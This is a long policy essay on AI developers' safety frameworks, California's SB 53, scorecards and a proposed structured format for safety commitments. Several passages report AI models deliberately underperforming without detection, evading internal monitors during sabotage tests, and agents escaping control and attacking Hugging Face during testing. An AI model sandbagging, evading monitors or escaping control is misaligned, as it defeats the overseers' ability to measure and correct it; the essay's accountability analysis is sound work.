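OpenAI says in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than Forlini's description, which has OpenAI assigning every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for manipulation, and it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It may have recorded tiers internally or in its reports to the EU, so their absence from the system cards does not prove that it never assigned them.

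Other passages support the Midas Project's case. OpenAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after adding safeguards. That passage contains no exception for cases where tiers are impractical. SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. If OpenAI did put Astra in a tier for loss of control, that tier is clearly part of those results.

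If OpenAI did not assign a tier, it would have to argue that assigning one was inappropriate or impracticable. It could point out that it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But loss of control was an odd category to leave unrated after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had published definitions for all three tiers only months earlier.

The allegation is therefore strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for cyberattacks and weapons, where OpenAI published similar ratings under other names, and weakest for manipulation, which has no tiers and does not appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether any omission broke the law.

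OpenAI has kept updating the Astra card. The card's change log lists four changes between the allegation on 14 September and the end of that month. They cover corrected health scores, revised alignment tests and new products, but not risk tiers.

### What software could have found

A simple format check could have caught this failure. A program would need only a list of the categories with tiers and a list of the models released since May. For three releases and three categories, it would have found nine empty fields. It could have flagged the first three on the day of the preview in June, at least ten weeks before the Midas Project's allegation, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model was.

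First, though, someone would have to decide whether the field is compulsory, which OpenAI's phrase "where appropriate and practicable" leaves open. A schema could allow the answer "not assigned" if the company gave a reason. OpenAI would then have had to assign Astra a tier, explain why it hadn't, or leave the field visibly blank. Even an explanation would help, because readers currently can't tell whether OpenAI made no judgement or made one and kept it private.

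A format check would have helped much less in an earlier dispute. The Midas Project had also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

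A record for GPT-5.3-Codex could have listed cyber risk as high, long-range autonomy as absent and extra safeguards as not required. It would have passed validation while the two sides still disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. A schema could have helped only if it had made OpenAI state beforehand exactly when the extra safeguards applied, including whether high cyber risk and long-range autonomy both had to be present. People would still have needed to test whether the model could work independently for long periods.

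### What a published tier would leave unknown

OpenAI left Astra's tier for loss of control blank. Tier 2 requires a model to match an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and to "reliably evade detection" by various methods. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and could sometimes get past internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI could have chosen Tier 1 because "sometimes" is not "reliably". It could also have chosen Tier 2 as a precaution, as it says it has done in other cases where it couldn't rule out a higher level. Software would accept either answer. To judge between them, a reviewer would need to know how often Astra escaped detection, in which tests, and how hard OpenAI had tried to make it succeed.

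A reader who knew that Astra was in Tier 2 would still not know which safeguards it should have, because OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without listing a set for each tier.

The system cards also describe models that OpenAI releases, while the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models during testing. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

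On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the two numbers may cover different periods or use different definitions. A schema could show whether they do by requiring a date range and a definition with each number. It could not ensure that the number was true, and an entry of "27" in a field for loss-of-control incidents would have passed a format check whether or not it was accurate.

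Even an honest count includes only the incidents a company notices. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions to the model, to keep models under control during tests. If those methods miss an escape, the company will not know to record it.

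SB 53's incident reports might not have revealed the missing incidents either. A loss of control counts as a *critical safety incident* if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 incidents may have met none of these conditions. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries that the state must produce from 2027 will be anonymised.

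The state's investigators could demand information that the public can't see, and they served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. But they accuse the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Without those details, even the state, with its legal powers, has been unable to complete the substantive verification.

The lawsuit does not settle the dispute about tiers. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A case about the tiers remains possible, since the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

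### The incentive to promise less

Critics can object that a law like SB 53 punishes companies for being specific. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that wants to avoid penalties can choose rules that are hard to break.

Suppose one developer, Cedar, promises in its framework to publish a loss-of-control tier for every model on the day of release, while another, Hazel, promises only to consider loss of control "where appropriate". If each then releases a model without a tier, Cedar could owe up to $1 million, while Hazel has probably done nothing wrong. Cedar would then have a good reason to adopt Hazel's vaguer wording the next year.

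Cedar could do this legally. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good, or the company to keep the old version online.

OpenAI's framework shows why the concern is realistic. The company wrote the document to meet legal requirements, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" may now protect the company from a penalty. Its lawyers may have chosen the phrase because tiers for loss of control are difficult to define, not to avoid a penalty.

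The evidence that the law has made promises vaguer across the industry is weaker. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but Meta narrowed its framework in March 2025, before the legislature passed the law. Companies evidently have other reasons to weaken their commitments, including competition and the difficulty of keeping promises about future models.

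Making frameworks voluntary again would remove the legal reason for vague wording, but it would also let Cedar break its precise promise without a penalty. The promise would still have some value because customers and journalists could compare it with what Cedar did. Whether enforcement benefits the public depends on how many useful promises the threat of a fine deters companies from making, and how many of the remaining promises it makes them keep.

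### Setting minimum contents

Regulators can reduce this incentive by deciding what every framework must contain. Hazel would then have to publish a tier too, and Cedar would gain nothing by copying Hazel's wording.

SB 53 already does this at a basic level. A large developer must address risk thresholds, one of the ten compulsory topics, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing them, so its answer can be vague. According to Ziosi, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be.

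It is less clear who could make that choice. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules on incident reporting, and requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to certain definitions every year. Neither provision expressly covers the contents of frameworks. The attorney general could argue in court that a very vague framework is not a "compliant document", but an amendment would give companies clearer notice of what to publish.

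In August 2026, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's general call for stronger safeguards doesn't commit it to publishing particular data fields.

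Detailed requirements also carry a risk. Ziosi warns that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early in such a fast-changing field. For instance, a compulsory biology quiz would reveal little now that Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of that kind.

A requirement to publish conclusions would age better than a list of compulsory tests. For each of the three kinds of catastrophic incident in SB 53, a company could have to state:

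- its thresholds and the highest one the model has reached
- the main evidence for that judgement and how uncertain it is
- the safeguards that apply at that level
- the reason, if it has not made a judgement.

Companies would remain free to choose and improve their tests, and software could check that no answers were missing. But Hazel could still set its lowest threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it. A state official with the relevant expertise would have to compare Hazel's thresholds with those of other companies and have the power to reject them.

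## Trackers and scorecards: reading safety documents by hand and with language models

To compare AI developers, outsiders have to read each company's safety documents and decide what it has promised or done. Researchers used to do nearly all of this by hand. Language models can now do much of the reading for a few cents, so readers may reasonably ask why companies should publish structured records at all.

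### Sixteen companies and eight White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. But no one set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

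Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this from public documents. They first turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. For example, the commitment on third-party reporting became two indicators, one for whether a company pays or rewards people for reporting weaknesses in its models and one for whether its existing bug bounty covers AI systems. With 16 companies and 30 indicators, they had 480 judgements to make.

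They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They began with each company's main documents, such as its safety framework, model cards and blog posts. Then, for each indicator, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023, and read the pages it linked to.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), compared with about half expected from random guessing. All four researchers settled the other 117 by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. For instance, it is unclear what a company must do to satisfy a general commitment to "protecting children". The researchers gave Meta the point for working with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms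 makes abuse harder to detect.

OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple had the lowest, at 13%, and the average was about 53%. A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so a low score does not show that a company broke its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private.

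A high score can be misleading too. On watermarking AI-generated audio and images, 14 companies got full marks, many of them because they don't make models that produce audio or images. A third possible answer, "not applicable", would have separated these companies from those that had done the work.

Wang and colleagues also report two different averages for protecting model weights. Their summary gives 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero. Their results table gives Palantir 100%, which raises the average to 23%. A simple format check that recalculated the averages from the 480 scores would have found the mistake.

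The evidence was more than seven months old when Wang posted the first version of the study in August 2025, and it is now almost two years old. The scores apply to the companies' flagship models at the end of 2024, all of which are now far behind the best available. The researchers published their search scripts and the reasons for every score, so others could repeat the study, but they describe it as a one-off.

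### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed only the quality of the safety frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They excluded system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of these and would have had an advantage.

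One criterion is whether the company has defined how much risk it will accept in each area, such as a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

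One researcher made the initial judgements on three of the four groups of criteria, and a second made those on governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. For each score, the team published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement. This material came to more than 100,000 words, covering just over 100 pages of frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median | Best score on every criterion |
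|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Its score of 54% is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

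Which company ranks first depends on how much each group of criteria counts. Stelling and colleagues weighted the four groups equally, which put Anthropic one point ahead. If the analysis of risks had counted double, OpenAI would have led by 32.2% to 31.6%. The choice of evidence affects the results even more. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this assessment. The website AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

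The researchers scored what a company promises in its framework, not whether it keeps those promises or has set its thresholds sensibly. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42.

This assessment went out of date even faster than the White House study. The top score went to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that works quite differently. xAI has since dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Keeping the scores current is laborious because a change to one framework can affect how the others are scored. When companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and then rechecked the other companies' scores for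 consistency.

### METR's comparison and AI Lab Watch

METR compares the same twelve companies' frameworks without scoring them. It lists nine elements, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and notes which companies include each one. Under each element it quotes the relevant passages, alongside the matching parts of California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Readers can judge the wording for themselves, but this takes more work than reading a score. For example, all twelve frameworks count as having an accountability element, but the companies promise very different things under it.

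METR first published the comparison in August 2024. As of early November 2026, METR's list of updates showed no revision after 9 December 2025, so the comparison still quotes Anthropic's old policy. METR's simpler index of links, *Published company policies*, has been more up to date and listed version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy by June 2026. The index is quicker to update because replacing a link takes a minute, while comparing a new policy with eleven others can take days.

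AI Lab Watch, a website run by one person, has a page listing the commitments that AI companies have made. In the post announcing it, AI Lab Watch asked readers to report missing commitments and promised to keep the page up to date. It also urged companies to announce good safety measures, demonstrate that they are taking them, and distinguish plans from binding commitments. AI Lab Watch rebuilt its separate scorecard from scratch in 2025, as described in *i made a new safety scorecard*, but it is unclear whether the list of commitments is current.

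A tracker maintained by a few people can easily fall behind when they turn to other work. METR spent much of 2026 reviewing risk reports and testing companies' monitoring systems, which was probably a better use of its staff than updating a table. But a reader who wants to know what twelve companies promise today has to go back to the original documents.

### Scoring models for six cents each

Automation could solve this problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes software that scores how completely developers have documented their models. Running it on 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

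To assess what a developer has published about jailbreaks, for instance, the software works in four steps:

1. It writes search queries about jailbreak testing for that model.
2. It sends them to Perplexity, which returns passages from system cards, blog posts and other public pages.
3. Three language models separately label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
4. The majority label counts towards the model's total score, in which jailbreaks are worth 4 points out of 100.

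Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. SaferAI gave xAI's framework only 16%, but the two results are compatible because a company can describe a model thoroughly while promising little about the next one.

Mamirov and colleagues do not give an error rate or compare the software's labels with human ones, so it is hard to know how much to trust the scores. Majority voting helps only if the three models make different mistakes. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong just under 3% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all misread the same passages. The three models also receive the same search results, so none of them can correct a search that missed the right document.

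Despite building this software, Mamirov and his colleagues recommend that developers publish their documentation as JSON, a common format for records with named fields, as well as in PDFs or web pages. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields. Their main evidence that a core is needed comes from 100 model cards on Hugging Face, in which they found, partly with their software, 947 different section headings. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

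### The case for leaving the work to language models

The low cost of the Atlas is a good argument against its recommendation. If anyone can turn the documentation of fifty models into a table for $3, companies hardly need to pay staff to fill in the same table. A language model can also process documents that are years old or come from companies that would never adopt a voluntary format. Researchers can ask it a new question the day they think of it, instead of waiting for a committee to add a field.

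Structured data can also be wrong, as companies' mistakes with XBRL showed. Researchers now use language models to fill its gaps. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) does this for segment data, the figures companies report for each part of their business. The paper notes that tagged values can differ from the filing itself because companies use custom tags and map their figures differently.

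These arguments depend on language models finding and reading the information correctly. Company accounts are a good place to test this, because the same figure appears both in ordinary text and as a tagged fact.

### How well models read company filings

Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, put 432 questions about figures in US company filings to six AI models. They asked each question twelve times, changing how the model received the information, which gave them 31,104 answers. Three of the results show where the difficulty lies:

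| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passages that a keyword search had picked from the web page | 47.2% |
| The right facts as plain text | 99.5% |
| The same facts in XBRL | 99.6% |

Once the models had the right passage, they could read almost any figure, so tags made hardly any difference. Replacing XBRL with simple JSON changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the errors came earlier, when the search returned the wrong passages or lost the structure of a table. These errors probably also explain much of XBRL's advantage in the earlier test on 5,000 annual reports.

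To rule out the possibility that the models remembered famous companies' figures from training, Du and Tang replaced the correct figures with invented ones and left the originals nearby as decoys. The pattern remained. But keyword search is crude, and the best AI agents of late 2026 can search repeatedly and open whole documents, so the 47.2% is weak evidence of how often they would fail.

In a test that gave them less help, models also made errors when they had the right page. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about recent filings from 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages, and the model had to give the figure, the page and an exact quotation containing the figure. Software then checked whether the quotation was on that page.

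The best model answered 84.5% of the answerable questions correctly with a valid quotation. Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check. In the basic setup, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong column or period. One question was about the change in Bank of America's derivatives over nine months of 2025. The model quoted the correct line, which contained four numbers, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145.

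Giving models a second attempt after a failed check did not reduce these errors, and for four models it significantly increased them. A model could pass the check by finding a quotation that contained its wrong answer. Letting models reason before answering significantly reduced the errors for four of the five ranked models that could do so.

All ten models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the strongest models would probably make far fewer mistakes. Nandula used the companies' own XBRL tags as the answer key to grade thousands of answers automatically. Mamirov and his colleagues had no such key for safety documents, which may be why they couldn't easily estimate an error rate for their scores.

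These tests show fairly clearly that special markup adds almost nothing once a safety document contains a clear answer and a model has found it. A developer could get much of the benefit of a structured record from an ordinary web page that answers a fixed list of numbered questions and keeps each answer at a permanent address.

### Who has to answer the question

A form also affects what companies write, because they have to answer each question or leave a visible blank. An omission is much harder to notice in a 200-page system card, and the Midas Project had to look for OpenAI's missing risk tiers one model at a time.

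Language models are less reliable at confirming that something is missing than at reading something that is there. Nandula included 125 questions whose answers were not on the pages provided. In the basic setup, the ten models correctly replied "not found" to between 78% and 100% of them. Of the 1,250 answers, 73 were invented figures that passed every check. The models had only three pages to search, whereas someone looking for a safety test result may have to search a framework, several system cards, a risk report and years of blog posts before concluding that it is missing. When the Atlas labels a subject "absent", the developer may have published nothing on it, or the search may have failed.

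Outsiders can identify omissions without the companies' help, as Wang and colleagues did with their grid of 480 scores. But a company can dispute an empty cell by pointing to a document the researchers missed, or by saying that they misunderstood the commitment. Better reading can catch missed documents but can't always settle what a commitment means. The researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs, largely because the text was vague. A language model that gave the same answer every time would be more consistent, but it would still be guessing what the company meant.

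A company that fills in the field itself can't easily disown the answer. If a tracker instead recorded the company's commitment to "appropriate" outside testing as a promise to test every new model, the company could reject that reading. In California, the company could also be penalized for a false answer about catastrophic risk, but it faces no legal consequences for a mistake in someone else's scorecard.

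The evidence from filings and scorecards shows only that easier reading cannot supply answers a company never gave. It does not show that a form would make AI developers disclose more. A company can fill in a form with words as vague as those in its PDF, and it can leave a voluntary form blank. Few companies used XBRL where it was optional, and small Italian companies left even compulsory tables empty.

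The two approaches can also work together. A tracker could use a language model to draft a record from a company's documents, then ask the company to confirm or correct it. That would take the company little work and still leave it responsible for the result. The company would need to check the labels especially carefully. Du and Tang report that models tested on *FinTagging* (2025), a benchmark built from 142 US annual reports, are much better at extracting a figure than at matching it to the right item in a detailed taxonomy.

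Anthropic already does part of this work on a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies. With it, they no longer have to guess which actions Anthropic thinks count toward its commitments, though they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic has kept them.

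## A safety commitment as a structured record: a worked example

Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments is written in prose. Researchers have designed several structured formats for information about AI, but these describe tests and models, so they don't give a company one place to record a promise, its deadline and its result.

### Formats for tests and models

xAI's former limit on dishonesty, a rate below 50% on the MASK test, shows what each format covers.

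*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) proposes 27 questions about who made a test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. A factsheet for MASK would help readers interpret xAI's 50% limit, because two tests that claim to measure the same ability can do so in incompatible ways. But the factsheet would be the same whichever model took the test, and would not include xAI's limit.

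An EvalCard would give the model's score. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that lists a model's results with the metric and prompting method for each, and has space for outside risk assessments. The paper includes example cards for existing models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has eleven capability results but only "N.A" under safety tests and outside assessments. Readers can't tell from the card whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some and didn't publish the results.

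Model cards cover a wider range of facts about a model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, studied 240 popular open-source AI projects and listed 217 items that a card could include. They report that existing documentation often lacks an update history. Without one, readers may not notice when a developer removes something.

### OSCAL and the FedRAMP cloud programme

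Some cloud security formats come closer to recording a promise. FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. In 2016 it began working with NIST, the US standards agency, on the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a machine-readable format for the security documents that companies had been writing in Word.

One of these documents is the plan of action and milestones, in which a company lists its known security weaknesses, how and by when it promises to fix them, and its progress. However, FedRAMP is retiring it, according to *Time for a Change* (2026), the law firm Crowell's summary of the new rules.

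Few companies used OSCAL. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations under its traditional process in 2025, and none of the submissions used the format. *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts*, a 2026 presentation by the OSCAL Foundation, reports users' complaints that OSCAL was too complex, that its flexibility made it ambiguous and that it lacked tools. It also says that FedRAMP shut down its own OSCAL work in 2025 and left the format to industry in 2026.

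FedRAMP is still moving to machine-readable records. In early 2026 it proposed requiring all companies to submit their security documents in OSCAL or another approved format. Most commenters worried about the complexity, and in March FedRAMP promised lighter requirements and more time. FedRAMP (2026) issued the final rules in June, which require companies to supply JSON files that are valid against FedRAMP's own schemas. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with later dates for some parts.

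The main new document is the Security Decision Record, in which a company must explain how it follows each rule, how it checked this and what an independent assessor found. Companies with traditional certifications must also give each security control a status, such as "Implemented" or "Planned". But FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) doesn't require a target date, so a control could remain "Planned" for years without the record showing that it was late.

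StratML, the format for government plans, pairs a dated target with its result. An AI company could combine this pairing with FedRAMP's fields for independent checks and versions.

### Two records

The format below does this. It is this reference's own illustration, and no company uses it.

| Field | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| `id` | A permanent identifier |
| `company` | The company responsible |
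| `scope` | The model, system or activity covered |
| `text` | The commitment |
| `binding_status` | Legal duty, public promise, non-binding goal or disputed |
| `target_date` | A date, or an event such as a model's release |
| `completion_test` | How to tell whether the company has done it |
| `status` | Planned, under way, complete, missed or dropped |
| `evidence` | Where to find the result |
| `reviewer` | Who outside the company checked the result, or "none" |
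| `prior_versions` | Earlier wording and dates, with reasons for each change, or "none" |

Every field is required, so a blank always means a missing answer. Each record also includes the date of its last update, as FedRAMP's records do.

The first record covers Phase 1 of Anthropic's project to design a highly secure research environment:

```
id:               anthropic-2026-research-security-1
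company:          Anthropic
scope:            Anthropic's internal research systems
text:             List the components needed for a mock-up of the
                  research systems under extreme security, and make
                  a first analysis of costs and timelines
binding_status:   non-binding goal
target_date:      2026-09-30
completion_test:  Inventory and first analysis finished
status:           complete
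evidence:         Roadmap update, 2026-10-19
reviewer:         none
prior_versions:   Target date 2026-05-15; changed 2026-05-05 to put
                  resources into other security work
last_updated:     2026-10-19
```

Even this simple record required some judgement. The completion test comes from the wording of the goal, in which Anthropic named two pieces of work but did not specify how thorough they had to be. The status comes from Anthropic's archive of past goals, which is more definite than its log. If the format also allowed "partly complete", Anthropic would have to decide whether that was more accurate.

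The record also covers only Phase 1, so it doesn't show that Anthropic did not focus on physical security in its wider plan. A company could therefore appear to keep every commitment by publishing records only for the easier phases of a project.

The second record covers the missing risk tier for loss of control in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

```
id:               openai-gpt-6-astra-loss-of-control
company:          OpenAI
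scope:            GPT-6 Astra, loss of control
text:             Estimate risk using tiers "where appropriate
                  and practicable"
binding_status:   disputed
target_date:      On release (September 2026)
completion_test:
status:
evidence:
reviewer:
prior_versions:   none
last_updated:     2026-09-30
```

An outsider can draft this record, but only OpenAI can fill the blanks, and it might dispute that it owed a tier at all.

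### Five queries

On 5 December 2026, five simple queries would return these results from the two records:

| Query | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue goals | The deadline has passed and the status is not "complete" or "dropped" | OpenAI's tier |
| Moved dates | An earlier version has a different target date | Anthropic's goal, moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Empty required fields | Any field is blank | OpenAI's tier, with four blanks |
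| Goals without a test | `completion_test` is blank | OpenAI's tier |
| Results without an outside reviewer | The status is "complete" and the reviewer is "none" | Anthropic's goal |

The first query finds a possible omission, which doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a promise. Its result also depends on the day someone runs it. On 10 October it would have returned Anthropic's goal too, because the company did not report the outcome until 19 October. If every goal on Anthropic's roadmap had a record, the next to become overdue could be the company's promise to publish a policy proposal by 15 December on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies.

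The second query shows a delay of 138 days but not whether it was justified. It could also report a change that never happened. If the misprinted deadline on Anthropic's roadmap had entered the record, the correction would look like a second delay unless Anthropic labelled it as a correction.

A company can easily pass the fourth query by writing something vague, such as Anthropic's goal of completing "a strong majority" of a private list of security improvements.

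The last query treats all outside reviews alike, though their terms differ. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR's observations date from 23 September, more than six weeks before publication, and concern a version that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. The reviewer field should therefore also state who paid, who could change the text and which version the reviewer tested.

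### Two answers about one threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements about its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

A database with a single yes-or-no field for the threshold would show a contradiction. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how both statements can be true. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold:

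- A model could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress to become twice as fast, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend would also have to seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting the first condition, according to Anthropic, and METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic based the statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build. Separate records would make the difference clear:

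| Field | System card, 9 November | Investor filing, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's overall progress and future models |
| Threshold met? | No, with some uncertainty | Yes |
| Basis | Assessment of one model | Expectation |

If the scope had its own field, software would not report a contradiction. But a reader who saw only one of the records could still miss important news. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If both records cited the same identifier for the threshold, a reader of the system card could use it to find the investor filing.

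A version history would also show how Anthropic's warnings to investors changed. On 26 October the company said it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Evidence for the expectation is harder to provide because Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. A record could require those details so that outsiders could compare the forecast with what happened. Without them, even someone with full access to Anthropic's later results would struggle to judge whether the forecast had been right.

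### Risk levels that don't match

Companies also use different scales for risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model has reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It says the model has not reached CB-2, which would mean it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

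Anthropic's CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk, but OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. A new model that is much more useful than those tools, but no better than what anyone can now download for free, could reach High. Its position on Anthropic's scale would depend on what Anthropic compares it with. A program that treated High and CB-1 as equal could therefore report a difference between two models when only the baselines differed.

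Other ratings differ in what they measure. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", taking into account how likely its safeguards are to prevent harm. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do. A model could have dangerous abilities and still pose a low overall risk if its safeguards worked well, so neither rating can be converted into the other.

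One solution would be to let each company keep its own labels and have an independent reviewer link them, much as European companies link their XBRL extensions to standard items. The reviewer could mark two levels as equivalent or overlapping, or mark a level as having no counterpart. Each link would also need to record the version of both definitions, because companies revise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

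Another solution would be to ask every company the same question, such as whether its model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon significantly more easily than they could with the tools available on a given date. Each company could answer yes, no or uncertain, and link to its evidence. This would make the answers easier to compare, but each company would have to make a new judgement instead of copying one from its system card. Two companies could still disagree about what "significantly" means.

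### Fixing redacted evidence in time

Some evidence for a record will be confidential. FedRAMP tells cloud companies to generalise sensitive details where they can. For example, a company that keeps its backup login credentials in a safe in the chief executive's office should say only that they are in a fire-rated safe in a secure location with limited access (*Certification Data Sharing*, 2026). FedRAMP does not allow companies to use this rule to leave out accurate information about risk.

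When a company can't generalise the evidence, it can publish a *cryptographic hash* of it. The same text always produces the same short code, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the codes for "hello" and "Hello" begin like this:

```
hello   2cf24dba...
Hello   185f8db3...
```

No one can run the function backwards to recover the text, and finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. Anthropic could use a hash for a redacted passage in a risk report:

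1. On the day it publishes the report, Anthropic calculates the hash of the hidden passage and includes it in the public record.
2. Someone outside the company saves a copy of the record, so that Anthropic can't later replace the hash unnoticed.
3. A year later, an auditor or a court obtains the passage and calculates its hash.
4. If the two codes match, the passage is the one Anthropic had when it published the report.

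Short passages need extra protection. If the hidden text were just a number between 0.00 and 9.99, anyone could calculate the hashes of all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Anthropic could prevent this by adding a long random string to the passage before hashing it, and giving the string to the auditor along with the text.

A matching hash proves that the text is unchanged. This would stop a company from rewriting its private evidence after an accident to make an earlier decision look more reasonable. The hash does not prove that the text is true, and it would still match if Anthropic had recorded a false test result. It also does not give anyone the right to see the text.

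### Who would maintain the format, and what it would cost

Even a good schema needs regular corrections. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) lists twelve updates to its rules and website between 25 June and 1 December. In one, FedRAMP corrected the field name "frrAssesment" to "frrAssessment", which could break any program that uses the old spelling. Users outside FedRAMP reported many of the errors. The maintainer of an AI safety format would need staff to answer such reports, publish new versions and explain how to convert old records.

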